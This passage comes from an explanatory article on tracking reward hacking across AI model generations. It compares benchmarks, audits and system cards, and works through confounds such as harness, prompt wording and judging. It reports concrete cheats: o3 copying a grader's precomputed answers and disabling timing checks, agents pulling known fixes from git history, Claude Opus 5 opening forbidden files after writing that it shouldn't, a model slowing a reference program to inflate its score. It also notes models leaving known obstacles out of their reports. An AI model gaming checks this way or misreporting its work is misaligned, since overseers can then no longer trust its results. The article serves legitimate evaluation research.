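# Fixed, held-out tests for tracking reward hacking across AI model generations

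## What a fixed test of reward hacking has to hold constant

Reward hacking is getting credit from a scoring procedure in a way that violates the intent of the task's author. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high automatic score, called the reward. The score nearly always stands in for something people want but cannot measure directly, so training can also strengthen behaviour that raises the score without doing the work. Language models now use tools to carry out long programming and research tasks, and they show such behaviour both in tests and in ordinary use.

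For example, a log-analysis task in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, a 50-megabyte service log and required a file listing the trace IDs that met some constraints (a time window, certain error codes). Doing this honestly takes about eight steps of parsing the log with Python, filtering it, removing duplicates and writing the file. In one run, o3 listed the contents of the task folder, noticed a grader's metadata file that the instructions never mentioned, and copied the precomputed IDs into its answer in two steps. The answer was correct, so the run was both a success and a reward hack.

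Researchers use different names and definitions for reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) prefers "specification gaming", which it defines as an action that scores highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend. It notes that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scoring procedure. A test of a finished model can only measure the second, broader kind, because the model receives no reward for its test score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" and does not take the word to imply deceptive intent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, counting a violation only where the record of a run shows a concrete mechanism, a knowing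 choice to use it (unless the act is itself deceptive) and a bearing on the grade. Thaman's rules flag any read of the grader's metadata, regardless of the model's intent, so the two sets of rules could give quite different totals for the same transcripts.

An exploit opportunity is a feature of a task or its environment that lets a model get credit without doing the intended work, such as the stray metadata file in the log task. The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and working environment during a test. The judge is the program, language model or person that decides whether a run counts as reward hacking. The hack rate is the share of runs, or in some studies the share of tasks, on which a model reward hacks. A model generation is one step in a developer's line of releases, such as from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.

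### Why the trend matters

Reward hacking distorts the measurements that companies and governments use to judge what AI systems can do. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains a 50% time horizon as the time a human would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

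| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest. If cheating becomes more common with each generation, a chart of capability over time will increasingly reflect how cheating is scored.

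The trend also bears on whether developers' remedies work, but a falling rate of reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean they do. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI could detect it. METR wrote that seeing far less of it in later models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares published results and finds them mixed on the direction of the trend.

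One reason for the disagreement is that most studies are snapshots, which rank many models that exist at one date. Thaman tested thirteen models, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve on a set of text games. A longitudinal series applies the same test at many dates, which requires a frozen testbed (the tasks together with the software that runs and scores them). In a frozen testbed, nothing changes between measurements except what is unavoidable, and the maintainers record each such change and measure its effect. The contents must also stay out of training data, because the test no longer measures the same thing in models that have trained on it.

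When a study tests several models at about the same time and plots the results by release date, the graph looks like a time series. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark, includes such a graph. The comparison is fair for the models tested, since they all face the same problems, but it stops at the newest model in the study. Extending it means running the next generation on the same tasks, with the same harness and judge, perhaps a year later.

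### One model, many hack rates

A hack rate depends on both the model and the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, reported an audit of o3 on two of METR's task collections, HCAST, which covers general software work, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where Luo and colleagues give METR's figure as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. In another case, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. It wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the synchronisation the scorer needed to time the code.

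METR offered possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness differed. All of these are properties of the test. The figures come from an early version of o3, and METR thought it had probably missed some cases. But to produce a gap of that size, it would have to have missed a much larger share of cases on one set of tasks than on the other.

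Later tests add more reward hacking rates for the same model, o3. Roth and colleagues plant exploits in games and use software to detect when a model uses them, which gives o3 a separate rate for each type of exploit.

| Test | Unit counted | o3's hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, reading the opponent's instructions | three games in a row | 0% |
| METR, HCAST | run | 0.7% |
| Thaman, standard tasks | run | 11.8% |
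| Thaman, harder variants | run | 19.6% |
| Roth and colleagues, opening a hidden solution file | three games in a row | 29.1% |
| METR, RE-Bench | run | 30.4% |
| Roth and colleagues, exploiting a bug in the game's code | three games in a row | 35% |

Roth and colleagues formally define the hack rate as an expected value over the runs that a given model produces in a given environment, so it depends on both the model and the environment. Luo and colleagues likewise do not treat their rates as an intrinsic property of a model, because the rates depend on the opportunities that particular tasks and verifiers expose.

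Newer models also score differently on different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. It scores 4.1% on the reward-hacking measure of the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. If one generation were tested on CheatBench and the next on Gray Swan's measure, a drop from 11% to 4.1% would look like an improvement even if the model had not changed.

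### Three factors behind one number

Suppose, then, that the test stays perfectly fixed. The hack rate can still mislead, because a new generation differs from the old one in several ways at once. A rough factoring separates them. It is a simplification for exposition and not a published result:

hack rate = P(honest work fails) × P(exploit found) × P(exploit used once found)

The rate of reward hacking is the product of three probabilities: that the model cannot complete the task as intended, that it then notices a working exploit, and that it uses the exploit once it has noticed it. The last is propensity, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether models are becoming more trustworthy. The first two depend on capability. A more capable model fails less often, which lowers the rate, but it also finds more exploits, which raises it.

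Three invented generations on one fixed test show what can follow.

| Generation | Honest work fails | Exploit found | Exploit used once found | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 4.3% |

Between generations 1 and 2, propensity stays flat, failure drops to a third and discovery triples, so the observed rate does not change. Between generations 2 and 3, propensity rises from 0.50 to 0.90, but failure drops to a quarter, so the observed rate falls by half. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the models held steady and then improved, even though the generation 3 model takes nine out of ten exploits it finds when it is stuck.

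Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld saw hack rates decline as models solved more of their problems, but they could not rule out that hacking had moved to tasks harder than those in a fixed benchmark. Thaman tested the effect of difficulty directly by building harder variants of each task, with more data, tighter budgets and extra checks, without changing the available exploits. None of the thirteen models hacked less on the harder variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate went from 0% to 1.8%, which means little on its own, but the pattern across all thirteen models is hard to attribute to chance. Roth and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their games and models when they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi.

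Making the exploits easy reduces how much the results depend on a model's ability to discover them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose easy exploits so that both weak and strong models would reveal their propensity to hack, and they accept that their suite may miss the more complex hacks of the strongest models.

To recover propensity from a hack rate, a test also has to measure how often honest work fails and how often the model comes across the exploit. Running the same tasks with the exploits sealed off gives an estimate of the first, and logs can show the second. Dividing the hack rate by both factors leaves propensity. But only runs where honest work fails and the model has seen the exploit provide evidence about propensity, and there may be few of them. In 1,000 runs, generations 1 and 2 would each have about 180 such runs, and generation 3 would have about 48. As the count nears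 zero, the test saturates and can no longer separate models, whatever their propensity.

### Where the product breaks down

Models can hack tasks they are able to solve honestly, so the formula's assumption that they hack only when honest work fails is false. In Thaman's log task, o3 took a shortcut when the metadata folder was available, but solved the problem honestly once the folder was gone.

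It is uncertain how common this is, but one study allows an estimate. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined Claude Opus 4.8 Max for the coding-tool company Cursor, using SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs with known fixes. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. When Cursor removed the repository's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so roughly three quarters of the successes that used a retrieved fix were on bugs the model could fix unaided. This estimate assumes that the restrictions had no other important effects. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, but its own model's score fell more than Opus's did, from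 74.7% to 54.0%.

Thaman reports a similar pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Closing off exploits cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while task success stayed at about 83%. But Thaman's measure of success already rejects fabricated results by recomputing the answer, so some of the exploiting runs never counted as successes, and removing them could not lower the success rate.

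The calculation needs a second term for tasks the model could have solved honestly: P(honest work would succeed) × P(exploit found) × P(exploit used once found). The last two probabilities have their own values for these tasks. In the invented example, suppose generation 3 could solve 95% of tasks honestly, finds exploits on 95% of those, and uses one in ten of the exploits it finds. The new term is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.0%, which brings the total to 13.3%. If generations 1 and 2 never hacked on solvable tasks, the hacking rate now rises at generation 3, where it previously fell. A fixed test therefore needs tasks at known levels of difficulty and separate results for those a model can solve honestly.

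### What else can move the number

Everything in the formula can change because the model changed. The test can also change, sometimes without anyone announcing it.

Replacing tasks changes how often honest work fails, and changing an environment adds or removes opportunities to exploit it. For example, the maintainers of SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks used in Cursor's study, removed the future commit history from its software images. This closed one well-known route to the answers, but Jain still used images from before the fix. Two groups could therefore publish results under the same benchmark name even though their tests contained different exploit opportunities.

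A fixed test has to keep the harness the same, including the wording of its instructions. Cursor saw more hacking attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding hacking lowered the rate in all five models they tried, though not to zero. Yet when METR added "Please do not cheat" to one o3 task in 2025, the rate stayed at 80%, according to the results that Rogero reproduces. METR used only 20 runs per prompt, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, if models respond differently to the same sentence, no single adjustment can correct for a change of wording afterwards. The test also has to fix settings such as reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it acts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they compared at both settings hacked more at high effort than at low, although the error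 bars overlapped in half the cases.

The way runs are judged also has to stay the same. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, METR compared inspecting suspiciously high scores with having a language model read the transcripts. Together the two methods found five hacks. Inspecting scores found three of them and the language model found four, so switching from the first method to the second would have looked like a one-third rise in hacking. Human reviewers also need to stay the same. In the study by Luo and colleagues, two authors independently sorted 39 runs into three categories. They agreed on 31, and the same person was harsher in all eight disagreements, so a new reviewer could shift the results just by being more or less strict.

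Leakage occurs when test content, or knowledge specific to the test, gets into a model's training. It can raise or lower the measured rate of reward hacking. A model that has seen the test may know where the exploits are, may know the honest answers and not need the exploits, or may have learned to leave those exploits alone. It is similarly hard to predict whether evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, will raise or lower the rate. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing tool. The copy of jq on its machine was newer than the bug, and the reproduction failed. The agent inferred that a fix already existed and went looking for it.

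## What comparisons across model generations have found so far

The largest comparison of reward hacking across generations comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and benchmarks to AI developers. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs from evaluations on five benchmarks, grouped into 29 cohorts that each contain one model's passes on one benchmark. A language model read every run and labelled it legitimate, unearned or a violation. A violation requires evidence in the transcript that the model knowingly exploited the test. In an unearned pass, the model got credit without doing the intended work, but the transcript lacks that evidence. A second language model then tried to overturn each label, and another settled disagreements. This review changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

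The rates changed most on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark of real software bugs. The table includes violations only on matched tasks, which are those that all the compared models had passed.

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks run | Tasks passed | Violations on matched tasks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 70 | 66 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 70 | 52 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
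| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 70 | 36 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 104 | 104 | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 104 | 104 | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 104 | 96 | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

The violation rate tripled between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, and rose even more steeply between GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both increases are too large to be sampling error. Fable 5 committed a violation on 25 matched tasks where Opus 4.7 did not, and the opposite was true of one task. For the OpenAI pair, the counts were 70 and one. In both series, the next model reversed the increase.

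### The effect of counting only passes

Luo and colleagues judged only runs that passed, so their violation rate is the share of a model's successes that it got by cheating. This rate can differ from how often the model tries to cheat, because it leaves out runs where the model tried an exploit and still failed the task.

Counting violations only among passed tasks can distort a comparison between generations. If a model stops exploiting a task it can't solve honestly, it fails the task, and the task drops out of the count. The tasks that remain are the ones that had less cheating to begin with. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13.

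To see how much this mattered, Luo and colleagues recalculated Fable 5's rate on only the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed:

- Fable 5: (36 − 12) violations on (49 − 13) tasks = 24 of 36, or 66.7%
- Fable 5.1: 4 of 36, or 11.1%

The loss of tasks lowers Fable 5's own rate from 73.5% to 66.7%, so it accounts for about 7 points of the 62-point fall. The effect is smaller for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra passed eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which Sol had cheated, and it had no confirmed violation on any of them.

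The rise and fall also appear when violations are divided by every task the model ran, whether or not it passed. Opus 4.7 then has violations on 31% of its 70 tasks, Fable 5 on 56% and Fable 5.1 on 6%. Fable 5 passed 52 tasks, 39 with a violation and 13 without. Fable 5.1 passed only 36, but 32 of those had no violation. Someone who looked only at the benchmark score, which fell from 74% to 51%, might conclude that the newer model was worse at fixing bugs, even though it passed more tasks without a violation.

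The cohorts also differed in the number of attempts per task, which affects the size of the changes. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt contains a violation. If every Opus 4.7 attempt passed and had the same independent chance *p* of a violation, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.245, so *p* is about 9%. If Opus 4.7 instead exploited the same tasks every time, the extra attempts made no difference and its single-attempt rate was still about 24%. In either case, the true rise was probably at least as large as the published one.

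For OpenAI, the strict definition of a violation makes the rise look steeper. GPT-5.1 Codex had only two violations, plus 29 unearned passes in which the judges found too little evidence of deliberate exploitation. GPT-5.6 Sol had two such passes. Counting these passes as violations changes the OpenAI series from 2%, 68% and 0% to 30%, 70% and 4%. The first step is still an increase, but of 40 points instead of 66. Some of the original jump may reflect how openly the newer model's transcripts showed what it was doing.

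The Anthropic and OpenAI rates also can't be compared with each other, because the Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, and the OpenAI models ran in the open-source SWE-agent. The tasks differed too. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 104 of theirs, which is surprisingly high given that Jain measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the same benchmark with the known loopholes open. The 104 tasks are a stratified sample of the 731 public ones, but since both models passed all of them, they are probably easier for these models than the full set.

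### Why the later fall may not mean better alignment

Most of the rise and fall on SWE-bench Pro comes from a single exploit opportunity. The tasks use real repositories whose bugs the maintainers have since fixed. A repository's git history, the record of its changes, may still contain the fix, and a model can then print it with one command. Across all five benchmarks, Luo and colleagues assigned the git-history exploit label 33 times to Fable 5 and 7 times to Fable 5.1. For the OpenAI models, the count fell from 84 to 1.

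A drop like this can happen because the model stops looking for the fix or because the fix is no longer available. Luo and colleagues therefore don't attribute the drop to better alignment. They took each cohort's configuration as they found it and did not equalize access to git history or the internet across models. If someone had removed the history before Fable 5.1 ran, its rate would have fallen even if it was as willing to cheat as Fable 5. The audit can't distinguish the two cases, because it would count a model that searched an empty history and then fixed the bug itself as a legitimate pass.

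The other four benchmarks cover tool use, test writing, command-line work and a broad set of professional tasks. Together they contain 433 matched tasks for the two Fable models. Fable 5 had violations on eight of these and Fable 5.1 on six. Fable 5's count is inflated because it had three attempts per task on the test-writing benchmark, while Fable 5.1 had one. For Anthropic's models, the large fall in violations therefore occurred only on the benchmark where git history mattered most.

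OpenAI's fall in violations extends beyond SWE-bench Pro. On the three other benchmarks that both models ran, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 15 of 150 matched tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 1 of 133. SWE-bench Pro's git history is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although internet access could also have differed between cohorts on the other benchmarks.

Some comparisons change the product line as well as the generation. Anthropic has an Opus 5 as well as a Fable 5, so the step from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is also a change of line. The same is true of the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI also has a GPT-6 Sol. Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a cleaner comparison because it stays within one line. So is Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, where violations rose from one to three of 67 tasks, a difference too small to mean much.

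### A fixed set of programming problems

*EvilGenie* holds more of the test constant. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems. For each one, they gave the model a folder with the problem, a blank solution file, most of the test cases with their answers, and the script that runs them. The model has ten minutes. It can read or edit anything in the folder, so it can cheat by copying expected answers into its program or by altering the tests.

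*EvilGenie* ran ten models in one open-source harness and used GPT-5 to judge their solutions. The May 2026 revision includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which did not exist when the first version appeared in 2025. This makes the paper a small example of the extension that a longitudinal series needs.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found no significant trend over time across all the models. Hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but there were only four of these, and much of the decline comes from the earliest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an outlier that hacked far more than the rest on ordinary problems. The researchers also caution that hacking may simply have moved to harder tasks.

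Differences in reasoning effort may explain part of the decline. Older OpenAI reasoning models ran at high effort and older Claude reasoning models could use up to 32,000 thinking tokens, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran at medium effort. If these models hack more at high effort, as those in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did, then part of the decline came from the effort setting rather than from training.

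Hacking on this benchmark was also rare from the start, so it has little room to fall. *EvilGenie* reports the following counts of clear reward hacks in separate tests with the developers' own coding tools.

| Model and harness | Ordinary problems (145) | Ambiguous problems (9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Codex | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI | 1 | 2 |

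The nine ambiguous problems have faulty tests, such as a test that accepts only one of several correct answers. Models cheat much more often on these than on the ordinary problems, and some of the ambiguous ones are almost impossible to pass honestly. Because there are only nine, one changed result moves the cheating rate by 11 percentage points. GPT-5 cheated on only one of the 145 ordinary problems, so a later model could improve on it by at most one problem.

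The totals also depend heavily on what counts as reward hacking. Sonnet 4 often wrote programs that handled small inputs properly and guessed on large ones. GPT-5 flags 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs if these heuristic solutions don't count, and 25.3% if they do. The judge is also given only the problem and the final program, whereas the judges in Scale AI's audit were given the whole run, so it can miss a shortcut that isn't visible in the code.

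### Planted opportunities in ten kinds of work

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) in September 2026. The study tested nine current agents on ten categories of work, including mathematical research, creative writing, chess and software engineering. Each environment gives the agent a task it should do itself, includes a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and defines the act that counts as cheating. In most environments, a planted clue leads the agent to the material it should not use.

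In the protein-design environment, for example, the agent must design a protein that binds to a given target, so that its manager can assess its ability. A leftover log shows where a colleague's accepted designs are stored. Reading the log is fine, but opening the colleague's designs counts as cheating, even if the agent reads only the first few lines. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected and then looked for the colleague's files. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, but its next command printed the start of the file.

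For most categories, the score is the percentage of runs in which the agent attempts to cheat. Software engineering is scored by task rather than by run. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is measured by how far the model's probability estimates shift towards the user's stated views. The overall score is the unweighted average of the ten categories. It ranges from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The figures IT Brew published agree with the paper's.

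An average like this can hide large differences between categories. GPT-6 Astra scored 47% overall, but 0% in software engineering and 100% in menial computation, where the agent had to factor numbers or find sums without running code. Most categories also have only 10 to 40 runs per agent, so the category rates are imprecise. If an agent cheats in none of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its cheating rate still extends to about 16%.

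In several environments, the checker doesn't accept honest work, which helps with comparisons across generations. The writing checker accepts only text that nearly matches another candidate's piece, the protein checker accepts only planted sequences, and the checker for counting jigsaw pieces rejects the true count. A more capable model therefore can't lower its hack rate by succeeding honestly more often. The rate depends only on whether the model finds the exploit and whether it then uses it.

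Phan and colleagues measured how often models found planted clues and how often they cheated after finding one. They tested two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three newer ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They used 69 matched examples: 20 on locating a photograph, 19 on creative writing, 19 on protein design and 11 on knowledge work, such as preparing documents for a client. They weighted the four tasks equally. The newer models found more of the clues and cheated more often after finding one, which suggests that they were both better at finding exploits and more inclined to use them.

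The paper's results show that this depends a lot on the developer and the task. These results cover all evaluated examples, which are close but not identical to the matched set.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph | 95% | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Creative writing | 95% | 35% | 53% | 100% |
| Protein design | 5% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
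| Knowledge work | 30% | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Average | 56% | 61% | 14% | 85% |

(The averages are simple arithmetic. Astra's figure for photographs follows from its combined score of 90% for photographs and jigsaws, given that it cheated on all ten jigsaws.)

Cheating rose sharply on every task between Google's two models, although the earlier one is a Pro model and the later one a Flash model. The averages for OpenAI's two models differ by only five points, which is within the expected error for about 20 runs per task. GPT-6 Astra cheated far more than GPT-5 on protein design and far less on creative writing, so a benchmark with only the writing task would have shown a steep decline in cheating.

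The harness is another source of uncertainty. The main results use each developer's own harness (its agent software), which can change from one generation to the next. Phan and colleagues reran six models in a common harness, leaving out the sycophancy tests. The average for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%, but its rate fell from 35% to 5% in creative writing and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. The larger of these changes are as big as many of the differences between generations.

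Even within the one paper, the benchmark varied slightly between agents. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 each worked on 20 jigsaws and the other agents on ten. The time limit for the jigsaws was 60 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, a mixture of 30 and 60 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, and 30 minutes for most other agents. These differences probably matter much less than the harness, but a maintainer who wants to add models for several years would need to remove them or measure their effect.

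The wording of the task matters even more than these details. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts, GPT-6 Astra's overall score fell from 47.4% to 2.8% and Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. The two models' scores had been nearly equal but now differed almost fivefold. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only to 58.9%. In a separate chess test, they replaced a sentence about beating the best chess algorithms with one about playing other players. After the change, GPT-6 Astra consulted a chess engine it could reach from its test environment in 15% of games, down from 90%.

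CheatBench also bears on the question that Scale AI's audit left open. In CheatBench's software-engineering category, the git history contains the known fix, and the judge checks whether the model tried to find it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never tried, and Fable 5.1 tried on 10% of tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro tried on 53% and 68%, so models could clearly notice the opportunity in this test. The low rates for Astra and Fable 5.1 in the audit may therefore reflect a real change in how those models treat git history. The test does not show when any such change happened, because the paper has no software-engineering results for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5 already scored 0%.

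Good behaviour around git history did not carry over to other kinds of work. Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of runs in the drawing competition and in all of its knowledge-work runs. Developers may have trained their models to avoid an exploit that had become well known. That would explain why cheating fell steeply on the benchmark with that exploit but was frequent elsewhere. Neither study tests this explanation.

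### What developers publish about their own models

Developers are best placed to run the same test on every generation, because they keep their old models and can keep the tasks secret. They publish some results in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its testing.

*EvilGenie* includes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also covers earlier Claude models. On a set called "reward hacking prone coding tasks v2", Anthropic looked for solutions that failed hidden tests and ran an automatic classifier.

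| Model | Anthropic: hidden tests | Anthropic: classifier | EvilGenie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Both sources report that hacking fell between these models. Anthropic gave figures for both models on the same set of tasks, which makes the comparison more useful than one between cards that each covered only their own model. But the "v2" in the set's name suggests there was an earlier version, so a figure from an older card may not be comparable. Changing only the detection method also changes Sonnet 4's rate from 5% to 14%.

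Outsiders can do little to check these numbers. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld point out that Anthropic has not released the tasks, tests only Claude models, and gives few details about its classifier and no data on the classifier's accuracy. They could not tell whether the 5% referred to all runs or only to those that passed the visible tests. On their own benchmark, this choice changes the corresponding figure for Sonnet 4 from 4.2% to 8.7%.

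OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. It also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test.

The blogger takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, arguing that evaluations become more misleading over time and the challenge keeps growing. This is plausible if models behave better when they recognise a test, because scores could then stay level while behaviour in ordinary use got worse. But scores would also stay level if nothing had changed. The comparison covers alignment evaluations in general, so it can't be used as a measure of the reward hacking rate.

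### Why results from different tests can't form one series

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of these measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

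News coverage of the launch gives these rates but doesn't describe the scenarios or explain how Gray Swan detects a hack. One scenario out of 25 is 4%, so a score of 0.8% can't be a share of scenarios. It must come from repeated runs or a graded score. Without knowing which, readers can't calculate an error margin for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%.

The tracker could become a useful series if Gray Swan keeps the scenarios fixed and adds new models. For now it is a snapshot. One way to extend it backwards would be to add older results from other tests. Three models appear in both Gray Swan's results and CheatBench, so comparing their results can show how well this would work.

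| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% | 7.1 points | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 62.8% | 12.1 points | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% | 27.0 points | 1.5 |

Both tests clearly separate Opus 5.5 from the other two models, but Grok has a higher rate than Gemini on CheatBench and a lower one on Gray Swan's measure. Neither subtracting a fixed number of points nor dividing by a fixed ratio reliably converts rates on one test to rates on the other.

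Scale AI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also matches CheatBench poorly. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 score 47% and 46% on CheatBench, but their violation rates on SWE-bench Pro are 0% and 11%. Most of the violations in the audit involved using git history, while CheatBench averages that behaviour with nine others.

GPT-6 Astra's 47.4% on CheatBench and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's measure can't show whether reward hacking fell between the two models, because the scores come from different tests. Putting them on one chart would make reward hacking appear to almost vanish within a single generation. Converting the second score to CheatBench's scale doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the method. Multiplying by the ratios in the table gives between 1% and 2%, while adding the differences gives between 8% and 28%. There is also no reason to expect a conversion based on models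 from Anthropic, Google and xAI to work for an OpenAI model.

All of these estimates are well below 47.4%, but they don't establish that the newer model hacks less. GPT-6 Astra's score on CheatBench fell to 2.8% when the prompt told it not to cheat. If Gray Swan's scenarios contain a similar instruction, GPT-6 Astra might have scored close to 0.8% on them as well. Settling this would require running both models on the same test.

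## Building exploit opportunities that stay the same

Even if an environment's files never change, a later model can have more ways to cheat in it. A model can only exploit the weaknesses it finds, and stronger models tend to find more.

KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor routines, scores each routine by its speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the model's routine. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) set a model to attack the benchmark, and it found that it could inflate the score by slowing down the reference program instead of making its own routine look faster. The scorer reported a speedup of 93,862 times. That model could read the scoring code, and none of 49 attempts without the code found the trick. But a stronger model could infer the trick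 from the speedup formula alone, and the hack rate would then rise even though the task had not changed.

Government evaluators have the same problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman sort the results into solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, 0.3% of runs succeeded by looking up the answer online. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% succeeded by fetching newer versions of the code and 0.2% by disabling checks. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench asks a model to exploit a particular software vulnerability, and 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the server instead. These figures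 are all lower bounds, and Hamin and Edelman expect that models that are better at solving problems may find new ways to cheat.

These opportunities were all unplanned, meaning the designers didn't know about them when they built the tasks. Designers put planted opportunities in on purpose and can detect when a model uses them. A fixed test needs planted opportunities because their number doesn't grow with the model's ability.

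### What different constructions hold fixed

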